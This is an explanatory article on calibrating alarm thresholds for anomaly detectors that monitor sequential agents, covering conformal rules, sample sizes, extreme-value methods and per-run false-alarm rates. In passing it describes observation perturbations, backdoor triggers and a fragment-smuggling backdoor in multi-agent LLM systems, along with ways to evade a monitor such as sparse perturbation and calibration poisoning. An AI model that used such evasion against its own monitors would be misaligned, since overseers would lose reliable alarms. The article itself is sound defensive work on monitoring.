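# Setting alarm thresholds for anomaly detectors on sequential decision-making agents

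## What does an alarm on an agent consist of, and how can it go wrong?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that carries out a task by taking one action after another. At each step it receives an observation (the screen of a video game, a robot's sensor readings, the text that a search tool returns) and chooses an action, which partly determines the next observation. Some agents learn to choose actions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Others consist of a large language model that calls tools in a loop. One complete execution of a task is called a run, or usually an "episode" in reinforcement learning.

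An anomaly detector is a separate program that runs alongside the agent. Its developers fit it to normal runs, and it then gives new behaviour an anomaly score, which is higher the less the behaviour resembles those runs. Somebody has to decide how high the score must go, and for how long, before the run stops or a person gets a call. That decision largely determines how many false alarms the operators face and how many attacks go undetected.

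### What the detector is meant to catch

Most of the attacks in this literature are either perturbed observations or backdoors.

A perturbed observation is one that an attacker has changed slightly, in a way computed to make the agent choose a bad action. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) describe an attacker who computes a fixed pattern in advance and adds it to the frames of an Atari game throughout the run, changing no pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this attack, an agent that normally won Pong by 21 points lost by 21. Adding the pattern took about 0.027 milliseconds, and frames were roughly 17 milliseconds apart, so the attack works in real time.

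A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) defines a backdoored agent as one that plays to win until the trigger appears and then plays to fail. The trigger can be a patch of 3×3 pixels in a corner of the screen. In two-player games it can also be a sequence of moves by the opponent, which does not alter the image. The paper also tests a crude variant, in which an if-statement swaps in a separate losing policy. Several established defences did no better than chance against it.

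With language-model agents, the trigger can sit outside the model. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) lists the prompt, the fine-tuning data, the documents an agent retrieves and its store of past experiences as entry points for an attack. The paper's own attack hides four encrypted fragments of a program in the results of four tool calls, spread over several cooperating agents. A component outside the agents collects the fragments after the run and executes the program. The agents still finish their ordinary task, and the run looks successful.

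A detector responds to unusual behaviour whatever its cause, so both faults and attacks can set it off. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment behaves (for instance, different gravity). Much of the evidence on thresholds comes from injected faults of these kinds, with no attacker involved.

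### From behaviour to alarm

The first part of an alarm is the anomaly score, and detectors differ mainly in what they compute it from. Tekgul and Marchal's detector, AD3, uses only actions. It estimates from normal runs how likely each action is to follow each other action, makes the same estimates for the current run, and scores the run by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses states instead. It fits a normal distribution for each action and scores a state by its distance from that distribution. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) introduced Visual Foresight, which predicts the current frame from earlier ones and compares the agent's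 choice on the predicted frame with its choice on the real one. Other defences inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.

The alarm threshold is the score above which a step counts as an exceedance. Developers usually set it at a percentile of the scores on calibration runs, which are normal runs that they did not use to fit the detector.

An exceedance need not raise an alarm. In Visual Foresight it does: one score above a preset limit marks the observation as an attack. AD3 has a persistence rule, under which the alarm sounds only if the score exceeds the threshold for a set share of a time window. (The paper's wording is loose here, but a share of the window is the natural reading.)

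The last part of an alarm is the response, which determines the consequences of an error. Nasvytis and colleagues give the examples of parking an autonomous car at the roadside and escalating a security alert to people. Visual Foresight replaces the agent's action with the one chosen on the predicted frame, while *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) proposed cleaning the observation. For the fragment attack on language-model agents, the response is to abort, which helps only if it happens before the outside component has collected the fragments.

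Tekgul and Marchal had AD3 suspend the game when it raised an alarm. The Pong agent then lost none of its ten games under any of five attacks, at either of two strengths. But a suspended game counts as not lost, so a detector that raised an alarm in the first second of every game would have done equally well. Their separate measurement of AD3's false alarms on normal games shows that AD3 was not doing this in Pong.

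### Ten scores, one alarm

In a short invented example run, the threshold is 0.60, and the persistence rule requires scores above the threshold on at least three of the last four steps. An attack begins at step 6. The alarm calls a person instead of stopping the agent, so the run continues afterward.

| Step | Anomaly score | Exceedance | Exceedances in the last four steps | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
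| 1 | 0.21 | no | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.34 | no | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.72 | yes | 1 | |
| 4 | 0.30 | no | 1 | |
| 5 | 0.26 | no | 1 | |
| 6 (attack begins) | 0.45 | no | 1 | |
| 7 | 0.68 | yes | 1 | |
| 8 | 0.77 | yes | 2 | |
| 9 | 0.83 | yes | 3 | raised |
| 10 | 0.80 | yes | 4 | continues |

The exceedance at step 3 is isolated. The agent does something rare but harmless, and the score falls back at once. Without the persistence rule, this would have raised a false alarm. The attack begins at step 6, but it has hardly changed the agent's behaviour at that point, so the score stays under the threshold. The exceedance that starts at step 7 is sustained, and the alarm comes at step 9. The detection delay, counted from the start of the attack, is three steps.

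That early alarm would also have been easy to miscount. Anyone who checks only whether an attacked run produced an alarm would credit the detector with catching an attack that had not started. Fernandez Arias and colleagues avoid this by recording the step at which each fragment enters the run, and they found that their detector flagged almost no runs before the first fragment.

### Counting the errors

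A false alarm is an alarm on normal behaviour, and a missed attack is an attacked run that produces no alarm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are under attack, and that the detector raises an alarm on 18 of the attacked runs and 49 of the 980 normal ones. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate per run is 49 out of 980, or 5%. One can also compute this rate per step, and the two figures can differ greatly. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

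Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common attacks are. With 500 attacked and 500 normal runs, the same detector would reach a precision of about 95%. This matters when reading published results, because test sets tend to contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a deployment would. Guo and Huang report a per-step recall of 0.753 and a per-step false-positive rate of 0.101 against one recent backdoor attack on Pong, using a test set drawn evenly from benign and backdoored agents. At those rates, precision is about 88% if half the steps are malicious, but only 7% if one step in a hundred is.

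Whether an alarm is false also depends on how runs are labeled. Fernandez Arias and colleagues label a run unsafe only if the hidden program was reassembled and executed. Of the 981 runs that carried fragments, 553 failed at that stage and count as safe, so an alarm on any of them is formally a false alarm, though most operators would probably welcome it. The researchers report the false-alarm rate for these runs separately, and it was higher than the rate of about 1% on runs without fragments.

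### The ROC curve, and why its area supplies no threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Each possible threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point, and a deployed detector works at exactly one of them. Tutorial notes from the University of Bristol trace ROC curves to signal detection theory, where they modelled how well a receiver picks a signal out of noise.

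The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) compresses all of these points into one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the ten-step run there are five normal and five attacked steps, which make 25 pairs. The attacked step has the higher score in 23 of them, and the AUC is 0.92. Here is what different thresholds do to the same ten scores:

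| Threshold | Normal steps above it | Attacked steps above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The AUC is 0.92 in every row, including the last, where no alarm is possible. Halving all the scores would also leave it at 0.92, even though a threshold of 0.60 would then catch nothing, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and not on their values. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) adopted AUC because it "sidesteps the issue of selecting a threshold". That is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator still has to choose a threshold.

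A detector can be good at telling faulty steps from normal ones and still raise its alarm late if the threshold is too high. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, injecting nine kinds of fault a third of the way into the run. The detector with the best mean AUC, 0.874, predicts the next state and scores the prediction error. On average its alarm came 271.9 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334, with runs that never raised an alarm counted as 334. It was late because the threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Faulty steps often scored above normal ones but stayed below that maximum until late in the run. A detector built on statistics of recent time windows had a slightly lower mean AUC, 0.839, but its alarm came after 49.2 steps on average.

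These delays need careful interpretation because they come from one environment, with 20 faulty runs per fault. They are also measured from the start of the fault and ignore earlier alarms, so a detector that raises alarms constantly looks fast. For one fault, the fastest of the eight detectors had an AUC of 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

Many papers also report performance at a fixed operating point, typically the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. For the prediction-error detector this rate was 0.378 on average, so catching 95% of the faulty steps would have meant flagging more than a third of the normal ones. But setting this threshold requires the scores of the anomalies themselves, which nobody has before an attack. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) raised this objection for image classifiers in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution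 detection performance*. They set an existing detector to flag 5% of normal images. At that same threshold, it missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images from one collection and 50.9% of those from another, even though its AUC on the second collection was 0.899. An operator can therefore use normal data to set the false-alarm rate but not to determine the detection rate, which depends on attacks the operator hasn't yet seen.

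### Why a run differs from a pile of single inputs

Methods for setting thresholds were mostly developed for independent inputs, such as unrelated images, but the steps of an agent's run are connected. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which causes a series of related errors rather than the scattered errors of random noise. They simulated this with noise in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a fresh random term. The leading detectors of the time judged each step separately and failed to identify this noise.

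Scores also depend on where in the run a step falls. AD3 ignores the opening steps (the first 400 in Pong) because early estimates rest on few actions and the divergence is high in every run. Mittag and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a detector whose scores rose towards the end of normal runs. When they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous, the detector reached an AUC of 0.812.

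An agent's actions also affect what it observes, so after a wrong action, everything it observes differs from what it would have observed otherwise. For this reason, Mittag and colleagues injected actuator faults into live runs instead of editing recordings. This feedback can also leave a detector with too little data. AD3 did worse on the game Breakout than on Pong because attacked games of Breakout often ended before it had enough actions to compare. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that AD3 may produce many false alarms in short tasks because it has too few actions, and that it is less sensitive to infrequent attacks. Tekgul and Marchal had conceded the latter point themselves, noting that an attacker who knows about the detector can perturb fewer steps, though this does less damage.

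## How is a percentile threshold computed, and how many normal runs does it need?

To compute a percentile threshold, the developers split their normal runs into two sets. They fit the detector to the first set and use it to score the second, the calibration runs. Each run gets one score, for instance the highest that any of its steps reached, because steps of the same run are too alike to count as separate evidence. The developers then sort the scores from lowest to highest. With 200 calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, they take the 191st score as the threshold, which leaves nine runs above it. A short proof below explains why it is the 191st and not the 190th.

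A common alternative is to set the threshold at the mean score plus a fixed number of standard deviations, a rule that *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, traces to Shewhart's work of 1930. The number of false alarms then depends on the shape of the score distribution, whereas a percentile needs no assumption about that shape. For example, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is exceeded by about 0.13% of scores if they are normally distributed, but by about 1.8% if they are exponentially distributed.

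### Why the fitting runs make poor calibration runs

Splitting the data leaves fewer runs for fitting the detector and for setting the threshold, so some developers use the same runs for both. *FourStat* describes quantile thresholds in general as coming from the scores of the training data. The resulting threshold is usually too low, because a detector adapts to quirks of the runs it was fitted to and gives them lower scores than it gives new runs that are just as normal.

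As an extreme example, suppose a run's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest run in the fitting set. Each fitting run scores zero because its nearest run is itself, so a threshold at any percentile of the fitting scores is zero, and practically every new run raises an alarm.

Most detectors memorise far less than this, and the error is smaller. Afzal, Gaggero and Asplund (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities*, built a detector for households that share solar panels and a battery. It is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal measurements, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on the training data, so 5% of the training sequences exceed it by construction. Their precision and recall figures for ten simulated attacks imply a false-alarm rate of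 7% to 8% on new data, if the test sets held equal numbers of normal and attacked samples. Reusing the training data to set the threshold may not explain the whole gap, because they collected the test data separately and it could differ from the training data in other ways.

### The conformal rule and its proof

Conformal prediction is a branch of statistics that turns the scores of any model into statements with a guaranteed error rate. Applied to alarms, it gives an exact rule for which of the sorted scores to take. Call the number of calibration scores n and the target false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where

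k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

A new normal run then scores above the threshold with probability at most α, provided the runs are exchangeable. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) states the underlying result. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent runs of the same agent on the same mix of tasks meet this condition, but runs from before and after a change in the agent generally don't.

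The proof is by counting ranks. Suppose first that the new normal score and the n calibration scores are all different. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to n + 1 (highest), so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The new score exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below it, which means its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α. Ties can only lower it, because a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm.

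The false-alarm guarantee holds regardless of what the scores mean. A detector that output random numbers would have the same guarantee, but it would catch only about a fraction α of attacks.

The "+ 1" counts the new run, which also has a place in the ranking. Leaving it out matters mainly when n is small. With 100 runs and a target of 1%, omitting it sets the threshold at the 99th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/101, about twice the target. The conformal rule gives k = 100, the highest score, and a rate of 1/101. With 1,000 runs, the same mistake sets the threshold at the 990th score instead of the 991st, which raises the rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

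Software often applies the rule as a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute it by counting the calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one, adding 1, and dividing by n + 1. Raising an alarm when p ≤ α gives the same alarms as the percentile threshold. With a p-value, an operator can also see how unusual a run was and change α without going back to the calibration scores.

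### The smallest usable number of runs

The rule can set the threshold no higher than the highest calibration score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1). With 24 calibration runs that rate is 1/25, or 4%, so a team can't guarantee 1% by this method, however good its detector is. A target of 1% needs at least 99 runs, and 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer runs than the target needs, k is n + 1. No calibration score has that rank, so the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that never raises an alarm.

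*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows this limit on six image datasets. One of the methods it compares used at most 50 calibration images, so it could not produce a p-value below 1/51, or almost 2%. At a target of 1%, it therefore raised no false alarms but also detected no outliers.

These minimum numbers are enough only when a single overall false-alarm rate is acceptable. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Similarly, a detector monitoring an agent that answers emails and edits code could raise nearly all its false alarms on the code. Vovk calibrates each category separately, so the guarantee holds within every category. But each category then needs its own runs, so five kinds of task at a 1% target need at least 495 runs in total.

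### The rate that one calibration set delivers

The 4% false-alarm rate from 24 runs is an average over random variation in both the new run and the calibration runs. If many teams each collected their own 24 runs, their false-alarm rates would average 4%. But a single team applies one threshold to every later run. If that threshold happens to be too low, the team's false-alarm rate will stay above 4% however many runs follow. Bates and colleagues therefore consider the usual guarantee too weak for someone who has to work with one calibration set.

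If the runs are independent and the scores continuous, the spread in realised false-alarm rates between teams has an exact form. For each calibration score, the share of all normal runs that score lower is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The realised false-alarm rate is 1 minus the k-th smallest of these shares, so by a standard result it has a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. Its mean is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), as in the proof.

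When the threshold is the highest score from 24 calibration runs, the realised false-alarm rate exceeds r only if all 24 runs fall among the lowest-scoring 1 − r of normal runs. The probability of this is (1 − r) to the power 24. For the advertised rate of 4%, that is 0.38, so more than a third of teams have a higher rate than advertised. One team in twenty has a rate above 11.7%.

More runs narrow the spread, but slowly. With 1,000 runs and a target of 1%, the middle 95% of teams get a false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues warn that a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 calibration points. By the Beta formula, this happens to about 3% of teams. They also show that the relative spread is roughly one over the square root of nα, where nα is about the number of calibration runs above the threshold. Ten runs above the threshold give a relative spread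 of about a third, and a hundred give about a tenth.

That is why general advice on calibration set size is a poor guide for alarms. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. That is enough for a target of 10%, because the realised rate will usually fall between 8% and 12%. At a target of 0.1%, the central 95% range for the realised rate is 0.003% to 0.37%.

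A team can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold. Vovk derives the exact condition. Let n be the number of calibration runs, j the number that score above the threshold, and E the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The probability that a calibration set yields a false-alarm rate above E equals the probability of at most j successes in n independent trials, each with success probability E. With 1,000 runs, E = 1% and a permitted 5% risk of exceeding E, j can be at most 4. The threshold is then the 996th-lowest score instead of the 991st, and the average false-alarm rate drops to 0.5%, but more attacks can go undetected because the threshold is higher.

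| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest runs, target met on average | Fewest runs, target met by 95% of calibration sets | Runs for a relative spread of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 99,900 |

The second and third columns both use the highest calibration score as the threshold. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) applies the same Beta distribution to an outlier threshold inside a controller and recommends using the distribution to plan how much data to collect. This planning will matter for most agents, because collecting 299 runs may be very expensive with a robot or a long software task, though not with a simulated game.

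### Testing a claimed false-alarm rate

When someone else has set the threshold and reports no false alarms, the strength of that evidence depends on how many normal runs they tested. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the probability that n independent normal runs all pass without an alarm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. With no alarms in ten runs, the exact bound is 26%, so the detector could still raise a false alarm on one normal run in four. With no alarms in 100 runs, the bound is about 3%.

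If some normal runs raised alarms, the same binomial calculation works with the number of alarms in place of zero. One alarm in 100 normal runs gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the false-alarm rate.

The zero-alarm bound for 24 runs is 11.7%, the same as the figure for a threshold set at the maximum of 24 runs. The two match because in both cases 24 normal runs lie at or below the threshold, and those runs provide the same amount of information whether they were used to set the threshold or to test it. The same runs can't be used for both, though. A threshold set at the maximum of the calibration runs can't produce alarms on those runs, so a report of zero false alarms is informative only if it comes from other runs.

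To support a claimed false-alarm rate of at most 1% in such a test, a detector must complete 299 normal runs without an alarm. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that a finite test set adds its own randomness to that of the calibration set. A measured rate somewhat above the target is therefore only weak evidence that the calibration went wrong.

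### Extrapolating beyond the highest score

A team that wants a false-alarm rate of 0.01% but has only 1,000 runs can't find the threshold by sorting scores. Extreme-value theory lets the team extrapolate, but it requires further assumptions. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) introduced the theory to anomaly detection in data streams and illustrated it with the Dutch floods of 1953. After the floods, engineers had to choose a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, accounting for waves higher than any on record.

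Their method is called peaks over threshold. It starts from a provisional threshold t, which Siffer and colleagues put at the 98th percentile of about 1,000 initial values. Some number N of the n values will exceed t. The method subtracts t from each of these and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. This distribution has a scale σ, which measures how far the excesses typically reach, and a shape γ, which describes how quickly large excesses become rare. A negative γ means that the scores have an upper limit, zero means that the tail falls off exponentially, and a positive γ means a heavy tail, in which very large scores remain possible. The final threshold for a target rate q is

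z = t + (σ/γ) · [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1].

When γ is zero, the formula becomes t + σ · ln(N/(qn)).

A theorem from the 1970s justifies this form by showing that the excesses of almost any distribution approach it as t rises. But the theorem holds only in the limit, which makes t hard to choose. According to *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021), a high t leaves few excesses and makes the fit unstable, while a low t biases the fit by including ordinary scores.

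The final threshold depends heavily on the shape parameter. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 calibration runs score above a provisional threshold of 0.60, and the fitted scale is 0.05.

| Shape γ | Threshold for a 0.1% rate | Threshold for a 0.01% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

The three answers are fairly close at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about the lowest rate that 1,000 scores can measure directly, but they are far apart at 0.01%. It is hard to tell these shapes apart from only twenty excesses, because the usual large-sample formula gives an estimated shape of 0.1 a standard error of about 0.25. If a team sets the threshold at 0.95 and the true shape is 0.3, the real false-alarm rate is about 0.046%, more than four times the 0.01% target.

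The published tests are reassuring only for moderate target alarm rates. Siffer and colleagues ran their algorithm on 15,000 independent values of Gaussian noise with a target of 0.1%, and it computed a threshold close to the theoretical 3.09. However, they measured the error in the threshold, not in the alarm rate, which can change a lot when the threshold is slightly off. A threshold 5% too low would have raised the rate from 0.1% to about 0.17%. They also tested the algorithm on recorded network traffic, with a target of 0.01% per 50-millisecond window. It caught 86% of the malicious flows with fewer than 4% false positives. This doesn't show whether the algorithm hit its target, because the target is per time window and the results are per flow.

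Newer work leaves the same gap. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that extrapolation can in principle reach rates below 1/N (with N now the number of normal scores) but tests only 1% and 0.1%, where an ordinary percentile is also available. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 excesses, and targets a rate of 1%. If 30 excesses make up the top 2%, there are about 1,500 calibration scores, and 15 of them lie above an ordinary 99th-percentile threshold. The fitted curve therefore smooths the threshold but doesn't extend it past the data.

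Siffer and colleagues also assume independent values from an unchanging distribution, and they leave dependent data to future work. A team can easily collect a million step scores from an agent, but those scores are not independent. Using one score per run instead again leaves only a few dozen excesses. Extrapolation therefore seems most defensible for stabilizing a threshold near the edge of the data, and hard to defend as a substitute for more runs.

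### Attacked runs among the calibration runs

So far we have assumed that all the calibration runs are normal. In practice they often come from unchecked logs, and some may contain attacks. A good detector gives the runs with attacks high scores, so they cluster at the top of the ranking, where the threshold is.

In the earlier example of 1,000 calibration runs and a 1% target, the threshold is the 991st-lowest score. If five of the runs are attacked and score above all the normal ones, the threshold becomes the 991st of 995 normal scores, and the average false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If ten are attacked, only 990 runs are normal, so the 991st score comes from an attack. The detector then raises almost no false alarms, but it also misses every attack that scores no higher than the mildest one in the calibration set. A single attacked run has the same effect if the threshold is the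 highest calibration score, whereas the median would hardly move in any of these cases.

Bashari and colleagues prove that outliers in the calibration set lower the false-alarm rate whenever they tend to score higher than normal data. On the six image datasets, with a target of 1%, calibration sets containing 1%, 3% and 5% outliers gave false-alarm rates of 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. Removing those outliers from the calibration set, without changing the detector, would have caught 17%, 55% and 96% more of the outliers in the test data.

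Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove outliers can lower the threshold too far, because some of the deleted scores are normal. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were outliers, a number that would be unknown in practice, the false-alarm rate rose to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%. Their own method has a person check the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only the confirmed outliers. This kept the false-alarm rate at 1% or slightly below and recovered all of the lost detection at 1% contamination, and most of it at 3% and 5%. Their theorem covers this method only if the number of checked items is at most α(n + 1), which would be ten runs in the example of 1,000. On another dataset, they exceeded this limit and the false-alarm rate still stayed within the target.

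For an agent, this means reading the logs of the highest-scoring calibration runs before setting the threshold. The reviewer has to be careful, because also discarding runs that are merely odd would again delete normal scores.

These results assume that the outliers are not adversarial. If the contaminating runs score lower than normal ones, they pull the threshold down, and the false-alarm rate can exceed its target. An attacker who can slip runs into the calibration set would more likely add a few with very high scores to push the threshold up. Testing the detector on fresh normal runs would not expose this, because the detector would raise fewer false alarms than the operator expected.

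## Why does a small false-alarm rate per step become a large one per run?

A run has a false alarm if any one of its steps does, so each extra step adds another chance of error. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps, independently at each step. The probability that a normal run of 1,000 steps raises no alarm is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so more than 99.99% of normal runs of this length contain a false alarm.

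If each of T independent steps has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − (1 − p)^T. To keep that chance at r, the rate per step must be 1 − (1 − r)^(1/T), which is close to r/T when r is small. For example, a 1% rate per run over 1,000 steps requires a rate of about 0.001% per step.

| Steps in a run | Rate per run at 1% per step | Rate per run at 0.1% per step | Rate per step needed for 1% per run |
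|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |

Guo and Huang report a per-step false-positive rate of 0.101 on Pong. If each flagged step raised an alarm and the steps were independent, 99% of normal games would have a false alarm within 44 steps.

### Exceedances come in bursts

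The steps of a real run are not independent, because an agent that gets into an unusual but harmless situation usually stays in it for a while. Exceedances therefore cluster. At a rate of 1%, there are still 10 per 1,000 steps on average, but they produce fewer separate alarms. If they come in bursts of 10 steps, a 1,000-step run has one burst on average, and about 63% of normal runs contain at least one, assuming that bursts start independently of each other. With bursts of 100 steps, about 10% do. In the extreme case, 1% of runs consist entirely of exceedances and the others have none, so the false-alarm rate per run is the same as the rate per step.

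Over 1,000 steps, a per-step rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any per-run rate from 1% to 100%. The only general upper limit on the per-run rate is T times the per-step rate. A per-step rate of 0.001% is always low enough for a per-run target of 1%, but it is far stricter than necessary if exceedances cluster heavily.

The false-alarm rate per run can still be high when scores at different steps are fairly strongly dependent. If the scores behave like the noise that Nasvytis and colleagues simulated, with Gaussian random terms, and the threshold is the scores' 99th percentile, a run of 1,000 steps has roughly two separate bursts of false alarms on average. Roughly 85% of such runs have at least one burst.

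Dependence between scores also makes the threshold estimate less precise. Suppose a team has 10,000 step scores from 20 runs and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, which leaves 100 scores above it. If the scores were independent, the relative spread of the actual per-step false-alarm rate would be about a tenth, by the formula in the previous section. If those 100 scores instead come in ten bursts, the spread is closer to a third.

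Differences between runs make this worse, because the task or the starting position can raise the scores of a whole run. By a formula from survey statistics, n scores in groups of m are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups. With 20 runs of 500 steps, the 10,000 scores are equivalent to about 200 independent ones if ρ = 0.1, and about 40 if ρ = 0.5. Recording more steps from the same 20 runs would hardly help.

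### Calibrating on the highest score of each run

If every exceedance raises an alarm, a normal run has a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. A team can therefore control the rate per run directly:

1. Apply the detector to each calibration run exactly as it will operate in deployment, including any smoothing of the scores.
2. Keep the highest score from each run and discard the others.
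3. Sort these maxima and choose the threshold from them by the order-statistic rule in the previous section.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm at the first step whose score is above the threshold.

The guarantee requires runs to be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this rule to robots, so that a successful run under the calibration conditions raises a false alarm with probability at most α. Nasvytis and colleagues also calibrate on run maxima for DEXTER+C, a detector that accumulates scores over time.

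Each run now supplies one number, however long it is. A target of 1% needs at least 99 runs, and 20 runs can't support a target below 1/21, or 4.8%, even if they contain 10,000 steps. Working with step scores would not reduce the number of runs needed. For runs of 1,000 steps, a team would need a per-step rate of 0.001% and therefore at least 99,999 independent scores, which would take 100 full runs even if no step depended on any other.

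Small calibration sets also make the threshold sensitive to outliers. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports robot experiments with 20 calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Under the order-statistic rule, the threshold is the highest of the 20 runs' maximum scores, so one unusual run can determine it. The paper attributes some detectors' low failure detection on some tasks to such outliers.

Controlling the false-alarm rate per run also requires a higher threshold. If step scores are independent and normally distributed, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, while a rate of 1% per 1,000-step run requires one 4.26 standard deviations above it. An attack that raises every score by three standard deviations would exceed the lower threshold on 75% of steps and the higher one on 10%.

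### Runs of different lengths

Longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, so their maximum scores tend to be higher. If the calibration runs have the same mix of lengths as later runs, the guarantee holds overall, but most of the false alarms occur on the long runs. Consider an agent whose runs last either 200 or 2,000 steps, equally often. If steps are independent, a threshold that gives a false alarm on 1% of all runs does so on about 0.2% of the short runs and 1.8% of the long ones. If the operator later assigns only long tasks, the false-alarm rate per run nearly doubles, although the agent hasn't changed.

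A team that can tell long tasks from short ones in advance can calibrate each group separately, as with different kinds of task. If an agent runs continuously, the team can divide normal operation into blocks of, say, 1,000 steps and calibrate on the highest score in each block, which gives a false-alarm rate per block. The blocks should be much longer than a typical burst of high scores, or neighbouring blocks will contain parts of the same burst.

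Run length can also make a detector look better than it is. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested failure detectors on robots that follow instructions such as "close the drawer". In one of their simulators, a run stops when the robot completes the task and otherwise continues to a time limit, so failed runs are always the longest. A detector that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. To remove this advantage, Gu and colleagues cut all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run before computing the AUC.

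### Scores that rise or fall during a normal run

A single threshold for the whole run works best if normal scores look the same at every step, but often they don't. Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench partly to measure this. Their spacecraft-landing agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. In the simulator LunarLander-v3, it receives eight state readings and chooses among four engine commands. Mittag and colleagues fitted the eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. In the test runs, the nine anomalies began at step 166.

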